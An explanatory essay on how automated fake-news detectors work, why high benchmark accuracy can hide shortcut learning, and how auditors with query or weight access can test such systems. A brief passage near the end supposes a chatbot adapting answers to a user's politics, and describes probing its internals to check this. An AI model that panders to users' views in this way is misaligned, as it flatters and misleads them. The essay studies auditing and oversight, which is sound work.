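# Opaque fake-news detectors: auditing, trusting and contesting automated moderation

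## How fake-news detectors work and what makes them opaque

A fake-news detector is a trained classifier, a program that scores a post, claim or article for being false or unreliable. Social media platforms use these scores because people publish far more than human reviewers can check. When a post scores high, a platform may remove it, show it to fewer people, attach a warning label or send it to a human reviewer. Most current detectors are neural networks, which calculate each score using millions or billions of weights, numbers that a computer adjusted during training and no person chose. The engineers who run a detector can inspect every weight and still be unable to say why a given post scored high. A model is usually called opaque when the people who need to know the reasons for its output cannot know them.

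A classifier needs a tighter definition than the phrase "fake news" provides. Caplan, Hanson and Donovan (2018), in *Dead Reckoning*, trace the phrase's rise to November 2016, when BuzzFeed News claimed that a selection of fake election stories had drawn more engagement on Facebook than the top election coverage of 19 major outlets. Donald Trump soon began applying the phrase to newspapers and broadcasters that criticised him. Some researchers defined fake news by the author's intent to deceive, others by type (hoax, propaganda, satire), and others by features associated with suspect articles, such as clickbait headlines or a recently registered web domain. A machine can do little with intent, which isn't visible in the text, but it can work with features. Facebook had applied as early as June 2015 for a patent on using machine learning to find what user-flagged posts have in common. Many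 platforms then rushed to adopt automated moderation in 2020, a month into the pandemic, as York and McSherry recall in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (2026).

### From a text to an action

A detector learns from thousands of examples already labelled true or false. These labels commonly come either from fact-checkers, who rate individual claims, which is slow and expensive, or from researchers, who label a whole publisher and apply that label to all its articles. Siwek, Stankowski and Stodolski (2026), in *Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection*, trained their models on the ISOT dataset, a public collection labelled by publisher. Its 21,417 "real" articles all come from Reuters, and its 23,481 "fake" ones come from websites that Wikipedia and the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had flagged as unreliable. This method mislabels accurate articles on flagged sites,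 such as a correct football result, as well as Reuters articles that contain mistakes. A network can do well on such data by learning to recognise Reuters house style. That style is a shortcut, meaning a feature that goes with the label in the training data but has no bearing on whether the content is true.

Next comes the encoder, the part of the network that turns text into numbers. It splits the post into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, typically a list of several hundred numbers. What happens then depends on the design. Recurrent networks work through the tokens in order and carry a running memory forward. Convolutional networks slide small filters along the text and respond to short runs of words. Transformers, the design behind most current language systems, compare every token with every other and adjust each vector to its surroundings, so that "shuts"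 near "hospital" ends up with different numbers from "shuts" near "window". In a typical design the network finally condenses the whole text into a single vector *h*, and a last step converts *h* into a score *s*:

*s* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w·h* + *b*))

*w* is a list of weights, *b* is a constant, and *w·h* is the sum of the entries of *h*, each multiplied by its weight. The formula converts any number into a score between 0 and 1. If *w·h* + *b* is 0, the score is 0.5; if it is about 2.3, the score is 0.91. In training, the computer runs the labelled examples through the network many times. It slightly adjusts all the weights, including the encoder's, to bring the scores closer to the labels, without anyone specifying which words should count.

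A detector score of 0.91 usually doesn't mean there is a 91% probability that the post is false. Scores match the actual share of false posts only if the operator has calibrated them, and a calibration that holds for one mix of posts can fail for another.

The operator then picks a threshold, the score above which the platform acts on a post, and decides what the action will be. In a hypothetical case, a regional newspaper posts an accurate story about the closure of its local hospital, under the headline "Shock and fury as county hospital shuts its doors for good". The alarmed tone reflects the mood in the town. The detector gives the post a score of 0.91, above the threshold of 0.85, so the platform automatically demotes it and far fewer people in the town see it.

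### What a detector takes as input

Suppose the detector in the hospital case reads only the text. It cannot check the health authority's announcement, the newspaper's record or the building, and a true report of something alarming can be worded much like an invented one. Caplan and colleagues anticipated this risk in 2018. They pointed out that established media were also adopting sensational, emotional headlines, and that systems modelled on the habits of large news organisations could flag smaller outlets for lacking features such as copy editors, mission statements or published retraction policies. A regional paper with an emotional headline could be flagged for either reason.

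Other detectors use data on how people share and respond to posts. Meta's *How fact-checking works*, a page updated in April 2025 that covers countries outside the United States, lists among the company's signals how people respond to a post, whether they flag it as false and whether their comments express disbelief. Gazeta's *Como funciona checagem de fake news no Facebook e Instagram*, a Brazilian press article, adds who is responding and how fast the content spreads. Researchers often represent such data as a graph, with accounts and posts as points and shares as the lines between them, and train a neural network on its shape. A newspaper could post the same words on two different days and get two different scores, because part of the score depends on how other people share and respond to the post.

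Activity signals can wrongly flag sincere behaviour. In October 2026 Meta apologised for temporarily deactivating the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest movement, and blamed automated systems that had taken down accounts with very high frequencies of posts, shares or comments, as The Korea Times reported in *Meta's board signals 'recurring' failures in election content moderation* (2026). Those systems judged activity rather than truth, so the case is only loosely related to misinformation detection. But a detector that uses activity signals could make a similar mistake when a whole town shares news of a hospital closure in one afternoon.

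A detector can also search for evidence. It picks out a checkable claim ("the county hospital will close"), searches a collection of documents or earlier fact-checks, and compares the claim with what it finds. Unlike methods based on wording or sharing patterns, this design uses information from outside the post to support or challenge the claim. It works less well for newly reported events. If the regional paper is the first to report the closure, there is nothing yet to retrieve, and a system that counts missing support against a claim will penalise the paper.

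Operators can now also give a large language model a post and a policy written in ordinary language, and ask for a verdict. They can change the rule by editing the policy, without collecting new labels and retraining the model. A general-purpose model without a search tool is still limited to its training data, which will not include last week's decision by a county health board. The model can also write a justification, but Siwek and colleagues warn that it may be a hallucination or may defend a correct verdict with incorrect reasoning.

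Real systems can combine these designs. They can also match new posts to ones that have already been fact-checked, which is simpler than detection but easy to confuse with it. Meta automatically finds identical and near-identical copies of posts that fact-checkers have rated and adds the same notice to them. This applies an existing human verdict instead of predicting whether a post is false. Meta generally does not add the notice to posts that make a similar claim in different words, because a small change in wording can change whether a claim is true. This caution is sensible, and it applies at least as strongly to a detector that scores posts no human has checked.

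### What platforms say they do

Meta says that outside the United States, it may temporarily show posts lower in people's feeds when its technology predicts they are misinformation, before anyone has reviewed them. This is the closest real counterpart to the hospital case. According to Meta's *Fact-Checked Misinformation*, these posts also go to outside fact-checkers, who rate them False, Altered, Partly false, Missing context, Satire or True. Meta dramatically reduces the reach of False and Altered posts, and reduces that of Partly false posts less. Accounts that repeatedly share False or Altered content lose recommendations, reach and advertising income for a period. Under *Our approach to misinformation*, Meta removes falsehoods only if they are likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm or could interfere with voting.

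Officially, a fact-checker makes the final decision and the detector only controls what happens until then. But for news, that interval is most of what matters, because a story about a closure is much less useful if readers see it after the public meeting. Meta's page sets no limit on how long "temporarily" can last.

Meta has begun replacing fact-checkers with Community Notes, in which users write the added context. It ended its fact-checking programme in the United States in April 2025. Its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, announced that there would be "no new fact checks and no fact checkers", as Engadget reported in *Meta is entering its post-truth era on Monday*. Kaplan said the notes would carry no penalties. On 9 September 2026 Meta announced tests of the notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries of Latin America, as a step towards replacing fact-checking there too, but gave no timeline. The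 Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, objected that notes are not an adequate replacement, partly because they often rely on fact-checks. This account comes from an AFP report in The Straits Times, *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). AFP, a news agency, takes part in Meta's fact-checking programme and so has an interest in the dispute.

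Meta says in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it has begun to deploy more advanced AI systems, which it had been testing to make enforcement more accurate. It does not specify in the report what kind of systems they are or how much of their work concerns misinformation. If an operator keeps using a detector after its fact-checkers leave, it loses both the people who could overturn wrong predictions and a supply of new claim-by-claim labels for training.

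TikTok (2022) said its systems would remove content on their own when they had high confidence of a violation, except for misinformation, where machine learning only helped to find candidates and trained moderators assessed and removed them. TikTok has since cut hundreds of trust and safety jobs in the United Kingdom over two years, according to reports cited in Full Fact's *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?* (2026). TikTok had removed a video in which a staff member of Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, gave advice on avoiding misinformation about conflict in the Middle East. It told the charity that automated systems had identified the violation, but later reinstated the video and called the removal a moderation error. TikTok had applied its rule on violent and criminal behaviour, so the case is not evidence about its misinformation detectors,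 but it does show an automated system failing to distinguish a warning about something from the thing itself.

### Why most flags can be wrong

How often cases like the hospital post occur depends heavily on how rare false posts are, and intuitive estimates of that frequency tend to be wrong.

Recall is the share of false items that the detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged items that are false. For example, a platform might have 1,000,000 posts, of which 1% are false, and a detector with 90% recall that also flags 2% of the true posts.

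| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| False posts | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| True posts | 19,800 | 970,200 | 990,000 |
| All posts | 28,800 | 971,200 | 1,000,000 |

The detector is right about 979,200 posts out of a million, an accuracy of 97.9%. Its precision is 9,000 out of 28,800, or 31%. More than two thirds of the posts that it flags are true. (A program that never flagged anything would beat it on accuracy, with 99%.)

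With *p* for the share of posts that are false, *r* for recall and *f* for the share of true posts that the detector wrongly flags, the general formula is

precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Precision is low when false posts are rare because (1 − *p*) is then close to 1. True posts are so numerous that even a small error rate among them can produce more false alarms than correct detections. The same formula explains why laboratory results look so much better. In the ISOT dataset, 52% of the articles are labelled "fake". On that mix, the same hypothetical detector, with the same recall and 2% error rate among true posts, would reach 98% precision. To reach even 90% precision on the platform with 1% false posts, the operator would have to cut the error rate among true posts from 2% to about 0.1% without losing any recall.

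Moving the threshold trades one measure against the other. At 0.92, the detector would no longer flag the hospital post, but it would also miss every false post that scores between 0.85 and 0.92. The right threshold depends on how bad it is to suppress a true report compared with letting a false one spread, which more training data can't settle. It also depends on what happens to flagged posts. A precision of 31% may be tolerable for choosing what a fact-checker looks at next, but it is much harder to defend for demoting posts.

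Companies' published figures rarely permit this calculation. Meta reports, as "enforcement precision", that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content that users produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. The denominator is all content, so this is not precision in the sense above. A platform that removed 1,000 posts in every million, 900 of them by mistake, could report that it wrongly removes only 0.09% of content, even though nine in ten of its removals would be errors. Nothing suggests that Meta's record is that bad, but the figure is compatible with such a record. The figure also combines all types of rules and leaves out posts that were wrongly demoted rather than removed. TikTok's claim to remove 99.3% of violating content, which Full Fact quotes, resembles recall, and a platform could reach a very high recall by removing nearly everything.

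### Who cannot see what

Suppose the newspaper's editor wants to know why the post scored 0.91. Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016), a paper on classifiers such as spam filters, fraud detection and credit scoring, gives the standard list of obstacles she faces: intentional secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and opacity that comes from the nature of machine learning and the scale at which it operates.

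Secrecy hides the score and the threshold from outsiders, including the editor, her readers, academic researchers, and regulators until they compel disclosure. The platform knows both and could end this form of opacity by publishing them, though it may have respectable motives for silence, such as fear that people will game the system. EU law already obliges it to give some reasons to users whose content it restricts. Outsiders who investigate for themselves can face further barriers. Caplan and colleagues noted that researchers who scraped Facebook for data on suspect news sites risked breaching its terms of service or the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

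Even if the platform hands over everything, including code and weights, the editor cannot use it because she doesn't read code. Neither do most judges and legislators, and the same may be true of the platform's own policy staff and the people who handle its appeals. Technical illiteracy of this kind has ordinary remedies, since she can hire an expert or learn to read code.

The model's scale and form make it opaque even to experts, including the engineers who built it. They can recompute the 0.91 score exactly and see that the final sum of about 2.3 comes from several hundred products, each of which depends on a vast number of earlier multiplications. But they generally will not find a number that stands for "alarmed tone" or "obscure publisher", because the network can spread one such trait over many weights, and each weight also affects the scores of millions of unrelated posts. The complete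 record of the calculation therefore contains no reason that an editor could accept or dispute.

Only the step from text to score is opaque in this deep way. Someone at the platform could explain in plain language, or find out with some work, which publishers or claims went into the training data and how they were labeled, why the threshold is 0.85, who decided to demote before review, and what share of past flags turned out to be wrong. A company that cites the complexity of neural networks when a user asks about these things is giving the wrong excuse, because it is keeping the answers secret.

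### Two meanings of "black box"

People call detectors black boxes in two largely unrelated senses, and Siwek and colleagues use both. When they write of the "black box" nature of transformers and graph networks, they mean that nobody can work out the model's reasoning by inspecting its internals. When they describe LIME, a method that explains a single verdict by submitting altered versions of a text and recording how the output changes, they mean an unknown function that can be queried. A plainer name for this second situation is query access, which means being able to submit inputs and see outputs, but not the weights or the training data.

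A detector can be opaque because its model is unreadable or because outsiders lack access to it, and either can occur without the other. A platform's engineer can have full access to a model that she cannot read. A detector might also be a short, readable list of banned phrases that outsiders can only test by submitting posts one at a time through a web form. Some trained models are readable too, such as the Tsetlin machine described by Siwek and colleagues, which bases its verdicts on explicit logical clauses. A demand to "open the black box" is therefore ambiguous. Publishing a neural network's weights widens access but doesn't make the model readable, and replacing it with a readable model doesn't help people who still have no access to it.

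The regional newspaper does not even have query access, so it cannot resubmit its headline without "shock and fury" to see whether the score drops below 0.85. The detector has scored one post, once, and unless the platform notifies the newspaper of the demotion, the newspaper will notice only that fewer people than usual read the story.

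## Why high accuracy does not show what a detector has learned

An operator can reply that opacity doesn't matter if the detector works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it acted on the body, because it visibly helped their patients. By the same reasoning, the platform doesn't need to know why the hospital story scored 0.91, only how often such scores are wrong. It can find out by running the detector on articles that already have labels and counting the mistakes. Anyone can check that count without reading the model's weights.

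A detector that was right 99% of the time on posts like the ones it will meet would deserve some trust, even if people couldn't read how it worked. Test accuracy may not measure this, because researchers usually make test data by setting aside a random portion of one collection of articles, often 20%, before training. The test articles then share their publishers, dates, topics and labelling method with the training articles. Any accidental regularity in the collection appears in both portions, so a detector that relies on it will pass the test.

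A small calculation shows how badly this can go. Two error rates matter for a detector *f*:

*R*_test(*f*) = the share of test articles on which *f* disagrees with the label

*R*_use(*f*) = the share of posts on the platform on which *f* disagrees with the truth

Suppose a rule flags every article from a fixed list of websites, regardless of what the article claims. If the researchers also assigned the labels by website, as in the ISOT dataset, this rule has an *R*_test of exactly 0. Its *R*_use is the share of posts that are either true stories from flagged sites or false stories from other sites. The test cannot measure that share, because its labels treat every story from a flagged site as false and every other story as true. A detector that could tell true stories from false ones would do worse on this test, because it would be marked wrong each time it accepted a true story from a flagged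 site, such as a correct football result.

### A benchmark solved without reading the articles

In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) investigated how far this happens with the version of the ISOT dataset on the data-sharing site Kaggle. Researchers have repeatedly reported accuracies above 99% on it. The audit is a preprint by an independent researcher, but its results are easy to check because the code is public and the main experiments take about twelve minutes on an ordinary processor.

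Most of the results are F1 scores. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* into one number:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The F1 score is 1 only if precision and recall are both perfect, and it is low if either is low. The hypothetical detector from the previous section, with 97.9% accuracy, 31% precision and 90% recall, has an F1 of only 0.46.

Verma began with a classifier that used only the dataset's subject field and none of the articles' text. It reached an F1 of 1.000 because the Reuters articles are all filed under "politicsNews" or "worldnews", while the articles from flagged sites are filed under six other names, such as "left-news" and "US_News".

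The field is easy to leave out, and a simple model that used only headlines and body text still reached an F1 of 0.9935. It gives each word or word pair a fixed weight and adds up the weights. But the text had leaks too. The agency's name appeared in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. Also, 19.4% of the test articles appeared word for word in the training data, where a model could memorise them. After Verma removed the name and the duplicates, F1 fell only to 0.9814.

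That small drop does not show that the model was judging content, because it had learned to tell a news agency's copy from a web page. Among the words that counted most strongly towards "real" were "said" and the names of weekdays, while "video", "featured image" and "Getty images" counted towards "fake". Reuters reporters attribute statements and say on which day things happened, whereas the flagged websites embed videos and credit picture agencies. Verma also found that deleting the 1,000 most heavily weighted words lowered F1 to 0.9263. Training on just 543 articles, 2% of the training data, gave 0.9334, and training on headlines alone gave 0.9265. These scores are ambiguous on their own, since a detector that judged content well might also survive the loss of a thousand words.

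Researchers call this shortcut learning, and it can happen even when the training procedure has no defect. Training rewards any rule that reproduces the labels. In ISOT, a rule about house style does this about as well as a rule about truth could, and is far easier to find. The dataset has no pairs of articles from the same publisher with different labels, so training on it can't push a model from one rule towards the other. Adding more articles of the same kind or using a larger network wouldn't help.

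### When the subject changes

Verma tested the point about larger networks with DistilBERT, a small transformer with about 66 million weights. Verma trained and tested it on the same articles as the best of four simple word-weight models. On the usual random split, DistilBERT had an F1 of 0.9993, compared with 0.9905 for the word-weight model.

Verma then split the data by subject. The training set combined real Reuters political news with fake articles from "News", "politics" and "left-news". The test set combined real Reuters world news with fake articles from the remaining three categories. This split also reduced the share of fake articles from 46% to 12%. Because F1 depends on that share, Verma also calculated it on samples of the new test articles that were 46% fake.

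| Test articles | Share fake | Word-weight model, F1 | DistilBERT, F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random split | 46% | 0.991 | 0.999 |
| Later dates | 11% | 0.977 | 0.992 |
| New subjects | 12% | 0.807 | 0.259 |
| New subjects, old balance restored | 46% | 0.943 | 0.689 |

On that mix, a program that flags every article would get an F1 of 0.63, not far below DistilBERT's 0.689. DistilBERT's precision and recall imply that it was doing nearly the same thing, flagging about 77% of the genuine articles. The word-weight model flagged about 5.5% of them, up from 0.6% on the random split.

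Those genuine articles were still Reuters reports. A model that had learned only the agency's house style should have recognised them, so DistilBERT had probably mixed style with subject matter and come to treat American politics in agency prose as the mark of a real article. Verma's split changes topic and section together, so it can't separate their effects. Under either explanation, the detector could misclassify the hospital story, a true report whose subject and publisher the training data may not have covered.

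Verma points out that the changed mix of fake and genuine articles and a badly placed threshold account for much of the fall in the word-weight model's F1. But the mix alone cannot explain the fall, because fake articles were just as rare in the test on later dates, where the same model kept an F1 of 0.977. With new subjects, the model also made many more false alarms, which lower F1 more when most articles are genuine.

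The threshold matters more for DistilBERT. AUC (area under the curve) measures how well a detector ranks articles, regardless of the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen fake article gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one, so perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. On the new subjects, DistilBERT still had an AUC of 0.965. It mostly ranked fake articles above genuine ones, but it scored most articles of both kinds above the threshold. The best possible threshold would have raised its F1 from 0.259 to 0.802, but finding it requires labelled articles on the new subject, and there are none when a story has just broken. A company that published only the AUC would make the detector look good even though it flagged three quarters of genuine reports.

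The validation results would not have warned the operator either. Developers normally hold back part of the training collection as a validation set, which they use to choose between versions of a model before the final test. DistilBERT's F1 on that set was 0.9995, slightly higher than in the ordinary experiment. Verma repeated the training with five different random starting points, and each time the model was nearly perfect on the validation set and very poor on new subjects. The reliability argument fails in this case because the model had an excellent, properly checked record that did not predict how it would perform on the new articles.

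Both models also did well when tested on more recent articles, as the table shows. *Robust Fake News Detection Over Time and Attack* (Horne, Nørregaard and Adalı, 2019) similarly found that detectors relying on features such as writing style lost accuracy on later articles more slowly than expected. These results are encouraging for an operator whose publishers stay the same, but less encouraging about what the detectors have learned. A publisher's house style also changes slowly, so a detector that recognises publishers would pass this kind of test for as long as they kept their habits.

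Finally, Verma trained the models on all of ISOT and tested them on LIAR, a collection of short political statements that PolitiFact had rated individually. AUC fell to between 0.54 and 0.57, and none of the models reached the 56% accuracy that a program would get by calling every statement true. This result is less clear than that of the experiment with new subjects, because the format changed along with the source. LIAR statements average 18 words, against about 400 for ISOT articles. A careful human reader without other sources would also struggle to say whether an 18-word statistic about unemployment is true. Still, the result shows that near-perfect scores on ISOT are not evidence of a general ability to judge claims.

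### How far other work supports the audit

Haroon (2026), in *When Benchmarks Mislead*, ran a separate test on ISOT. A transformer and two word-weight models all reached an F1 of 1.000 within the dataset. When Haroon trained the transformer on ISOT and tested it on WELFake, another English collection, its accuracy was 50%, and reversing the two datasets gave the same result. This agrees with Verma but deserves little weight, because it comes from another single-author preprint and some of its numbers can't be right. Haroon reports an F1 of 0.006, averaged over the two classes, alongside 50% accuracy on a balanced test, but even a program that gave every article the same verdict would get an F1 of 0.33. WELFake also takes some of its articles from Reuters, so a model that had learned to recognise Reuters should have done somewhat better than chance.

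Haroon's experiments with Urdu news are more informative. In one Urdu dataset, the fake articles averaged 117 words and the real ones 35. A transformer trained on it classified 13,350 of the 13,388 articles in a second dataset as fake, although half of them were real. Articles in the second dataset averaged about 165 words, so a model that treated length as a sign of falsehood would produce this result. But when Haroon cut every article in the first dataset to 50 words and retrained the model, F1 within that dataset fell only from 0.929 to 0.922, so the model could evidently use other features. Haroon does not report testing the retrained model on the second dataset, which would settle whether length explains the errors there.

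### Making the cue and the truth disagree

Any two datasets differ in many ways at once. *Truth over Tricks* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead changed one cue at a time, using seven detectors and 16 datasets. Five of the detectors were trained on the data, including three with features to resist bias. The other two were general-purpose language models, Mistral and Llama 3, which the researchers asked for a verdict without training them first.

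To test sentiment as a cue, the researchers had a language model rewrite texts in a positive or negative tone while keeping their content. In the training data, true items were positive and false items were negative. The test data reversed this pairing.

An ordinary test can't show whether a detector judges content or relies on a cue such as sentiment, because the cue usually matches the truth and a detector scores well by following either. If a test reverses the link between sentiment and truth, a detector that judges content would do about as well as before, and one that guesses would be right half the time. A detector that relies on sentiment would label true items false and false items true, so its accuracy would approach 0%. Accuracy far below 50% on the reversed test is strong evidence of a learned cue, since guessing wouldn't produce it.

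The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, over the 16 datasets. Besides sentiment, it covers formal or informal tone and simple or complex words. BERT and DeBERTa are ordinary trained detectors, while CMTR, DISC and CATCH have protection against bias.

| Detector | No cue added | Sentiment reversed | Tone reversed | Word choice reversed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BERT | 78.1 | 9.1 | 8.8 | 7.0 |
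| DeBERTa | 80.2 | 19.2 | 6.7 | 6.4 |
| CMTR | 76.9 | 10.7 | 10.8 | 8.9 |
| DISC | 78.4 | 8.9 | 9.0 | 6.8 |
| CATCH | 78.2 | 17.0 | 14.9 | 16.1 |
| Mistral (prompted) | 53.9 | 51.9 | 54.3 | 54.3 |
| Llama 3 (prompted) | 58.8 | 52.6 | 56.4 | 56.9 |

Every trained detector did much worse on the rewritten texts, including those with built-in protection. The rewriting probably hadn't just garbled the texts, because the trained detectors stayed at 73% to 75% when the researchers asked for rewrites in the voice of a young or old author, or a male or female one. Human judges couldn't reliably tell which author the model had been imitating, so these rewrites gave the detectors hardly any cue to learn. Wan and colleagues also ran their sentiment-trained DeBERTa detectors on two sentiment tests unrelated to misinformation. Accuracy had improved by up to 26.7%, which shows that the detectors had partly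 learned to classify sentiment.

These results may not carry over to a detector on a real platform, because the cue matched the label almost perfectly during training and nothing penalised a model for using it, whereas real data are messier. The experiment shows that trained detectors readily use an easy cue instead of the content when one is available, but not that any particular platform's detector uses sentiment. Wan and colleagues partly addressed this by also sorting existing, unaltered texts by the cues they already contained. On Pheme, a collection of rumours from Twitter, DeBERTa's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 31.0% when they reversed the natural link between sentiment and the label. On one of the Kaggle datasets it stayed at 100%, which could mean that the detector was using the content there, or that it had found some other cue that was stronger than sentiment.

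To test the detectors without differences in style, the researchers built two datasets of plain factual sentences. They turned quiz-style questions into statements, such as one giving the date of the last visit to the moon, and made false versions by swapping in a wrong answer. The detectors did only slightly better than guessing, which isn't surprising, since they couldn't look anything up.

The prompted language models' accuracy held steady, which Wan and colleagues call robustness. But nobody had trained these models on the altered data, so they had no chance to learn the planted cue, and the experiment couldn't show whether they would rely on it. They also had little accuracy to lose, since they started at 54% and 59%. Both are older models, so their low scores are little evidence of what current ones can do. The experiment also doesn't test whether prompted models learned other shortcuts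 in their original training, such as distrusting alarmed headlines.

Changing the training data helps somewhat. Wan and colleagues tried to remove the cues by having a language model paraphrase or summarise every text before training and testing. In the word-choice experiment, paraphrasing raised BERT from 7.0% to 63.4%, well short of the 78.1% it had with no cue added. In the sentiment experiment, summaries gave BERT its best result, 40.0%, so it was still following the cue more often than not. A neutral summary of the hospital story would presumably drop "shock and fury", which might be enough for the detector to classify it correctly. But summarising would also add a second opaque model, which could introduce errors into the story.

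### Labels taken from the publisher

Much of the trouble with ISOT comes from labelling articles by publisher. Park, Ellezhuthil and colleagues (2023) checked this practice by assessing the credibility and political leaning of 1,000 news articles individually. Rutgers University reports that source-based labels matched article-based ones only 51% of the time. That is a very weak match for labels that other researchers use as ground truth, though it doesn't mean that half of them are false, because the researchers were rating journalistic quality rather than truth.

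Unlike random labelling errors, which would make a detector less accurate for everyone, errors that come from publisher labels always run against flagged sites and in favour of respected ones. The trained detector extends this pattern to publishers it has never seen, according to how much they resemble one group or the other. The regional paper in the hospital case may be on nobody's list of unreliable sites, but a detector trained on ISOT would still tend to group it with listed sites if its headlines are emotional and its web pages are full of embedded videos. Testing on held-out articles would never reveal this, because the test labels contain the same bias.

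An operator might fairly answer that platforms don't rely on ISOT. They can test on their own posts, with labels that fact-checkers assigned claim by claim. That is a much better test, and it removes the most obvious shortcut. But an average over all posts can still conceal a group for which the detector works badly. Say that 1% of the true posts on a platform are reports from small newspapers with alarmed headlines. If the detector flags half of these and 1.5% of all other true posts, its overall rate of false alarms is

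0.01 × 0.50 + 0.99 × 0.015 ≈ 0.02

or 2%, the same figure as for the hypothetical detector in the previous section. The operator can report that it wrongly flags only one true post in fifty, and be telling the truth, while small newspapers lose every second story of this kind. To discover this, someone has to suspect that small newspapers are a group worth counting separately.

### A readable model can still be wrong

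Neural networks are not the only models with this problem. The simplest models in Verma's audit give each word or word pair one weight, and the score depends on the sum of those weights. Anyone can print out and read the full list, yet these models also learned to recognise the publisher. A model can be readable and still rely on features that have no bearing on the truth, and training on the ISOT data would encourage this in readable and opaque models alike.

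Readability did make the fault much easier to find. A journalist who saw "Getty images" counting towards "fake" could object on the spot, without a second dataset or any knowledge of machine learning. With DistilBERT there is no such list to print. Attribution methods try to produce one, with mixed success, and otherwise a researcher has to guess which shortcut the model might have taken and then build a test in which the shortcut fails. This is where the reliability argument goes wrong. Test results can stand in for reading the model only if the tests include cases where the likely shortcuts and the truth point in different directions, and an ordinary held-out test set contains few such cases or none. (People who want to evade a detector have good reason to look for the same cases.)

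Reading the list also has limits. Verma's list had up to 50,000 entries, and deleting the worst thousand barely changed the results, because a news agency's style shows in nearly every sentence it publishes. Someone who read the whole list would understand what the model was doing but could not fix it by deleting words. Verma proposes changing the data by collecting accurate and inaccurate articles from the same publisher, such as stories that a newspaper later corrected or retracted. A model trained on those could no longer get the right answer by recognising the publisher.

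## What an audit can establish about an opaque detector

A platform could run all these tests on its own detector and publish only the flattering results. Regulators and researchers therefore call for audits, which are structured checks of whether a system meets a stated requirement. Audits vary widely, so a clean result means little unless the reader knows who the auditor was, what standard they applied, and what they had access to.

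Whether an auditor counts the demotion of the hospital story as a mistake depends on the standard used. An auditor who compares verdicts with the facts will count it as a mistake, because the story was accurate. An auditor who checks whether the platform follows its own rules will count it as correct, because the post scored above the threshold. An auditor who checks compliance with EU law may check only whether the platform has published an error rate, without ever looking at the post.

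Who does the checking also matters. The platform's own staff can see everything but have reasons to be lenient. An outside firm is more independent, but the platform may be paying its fee. A university researcher has no such tie, but usually sees only what the platform agrees to show.

### When moderators disagree about the right answer

To count a detector's mistakes, an auditor needs to know the right decision in each case. For the hospital story, the auditor could find this out by calling the health authority. But many moderation decisions depend on judgment, so auditors rely on human reviewers, who may disagree.

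Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026), in *The Gray Area*, measured how often moderators disagree on Reddit, where volunteers moderate each community with the help of bots. They collected public logs of 4.3 million approvals and removals in 24 communities over the five years ending in November 2022. They counted a comment as disputed if at least two moderators, human or automated, made opposite decisions about it.

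Alipour and colleagues' main finding is that moderators dispute one case in seven, but they base this on the share of logged actions that belong to disputed cases, 13.54%, rather than the share of cases. Every disputed comment has at least two actions, so by the study's totals, at most about 8% of the 3.7 million comments can have been disputed. Of the actions in disputed cases, 46% belonged to cases in which a bot took part. The study also reports that a bot acted first and a human last in 87% of disputes, which is hard to reconcile with the 46% figure, and it doesn't explain the discrepancy.

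The evidence is clearer that the bots erred toward removing comments. When a bot acted first in a dispute, it removed the comment 95% of the time, and a human usually restored it. One bot removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because a filter for transgender topics matched the letters "tren".

These rates may not hold for misinformation detectors. The communities had volunteered to publish their logs and were mostly political, the study did not single out false claims, and many of the bots were simple keyword filters. But disagreement between reviewers complicates an audit of any detector. If two competent reviewers would disagree about 5% of a detector's removals, a reported rise in its precision from 97% to 98% may be due only to a change of reviewers.

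Auditors can also change the result by choosing which cases to include. Alipour and colleagues asked six language models to predict moderators' final decisions. The best, Llama 70B, had an F1 score (averaged over approvals and removals) of 0.61 on comments that human moderators had handled without dispute and about 0.51 on disputed ones. Neither score is good, and 0.51 is little better than guessing. An auditor who dropped the disputed comments as unclear would have given the same model a higher score.

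### What queries, weights and records reveal

Even with an agreed standard, an auditor can only test what the platform makes available. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares what auditors can conclude from different kinds of access. The paper is about AI systems in general, mostly large generative models, but its distinctions fit detectors well.

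With query access, an auditor can submit the hospital story twice, once with "shock and fury" in the headline and once without. If the score falls from 0.91 to 0.60, the auditor has shown that the wording affects the score, without needing the model's weights. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that query access is the minimum for any informative audit, because it provides evidence about the actual system rather than someone's description of it. Queries are also easy to repeat, and they work on any type of model.

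Casper and colleagues accept that queries can expose failures. Their objection is that queries can't rule failures out, since nobody can submit every possible post. Suppose a detector wrongly flags a share *q* of true posts. The chance that an auditor submits *n* random true posts and sees no mistake is

(1 − *q*)^*n*

If a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of true posts, an auditor who submits 1,000 randomly chosen true posts has a 37% chance of finding no errors. On a platform with a hundred million true posts, that detector would wrongly flag 100,000 of them. Random sampling lets the auditor put a limit on the overall error rate, but it can easily miss a fault confined to an unusual phrase or a rare kind of publisher.

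An auditor with the weights can search for failures more efficiently. She can calculate how the score responds to small changes in the numbers that represent the text, and use this to look for wordings that produce a wrong verdict. This is harder with text than with images, because words can't change by tiny amounts. She can also test what information the network encodes. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may adapt its answers to the user's politics. If a second classifier cannot predict from the chatbot's internal numbers whether the user is liberal or conservative, that is better evidence against such pandering than many harmless answers would be.

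An auditor could run the same test on the detector's vector *h* to see whether it separates small newspapers from large ones. A negative result would be reassuring but not conclusive, because a better classifier might still find the difference. If the test did separate them, that would show that *h* contains the information, but not that the detector uses it. Casper and colleagues concede that such methods are imperfect and that nobody yet knows how to analyse large networks thoroughly.

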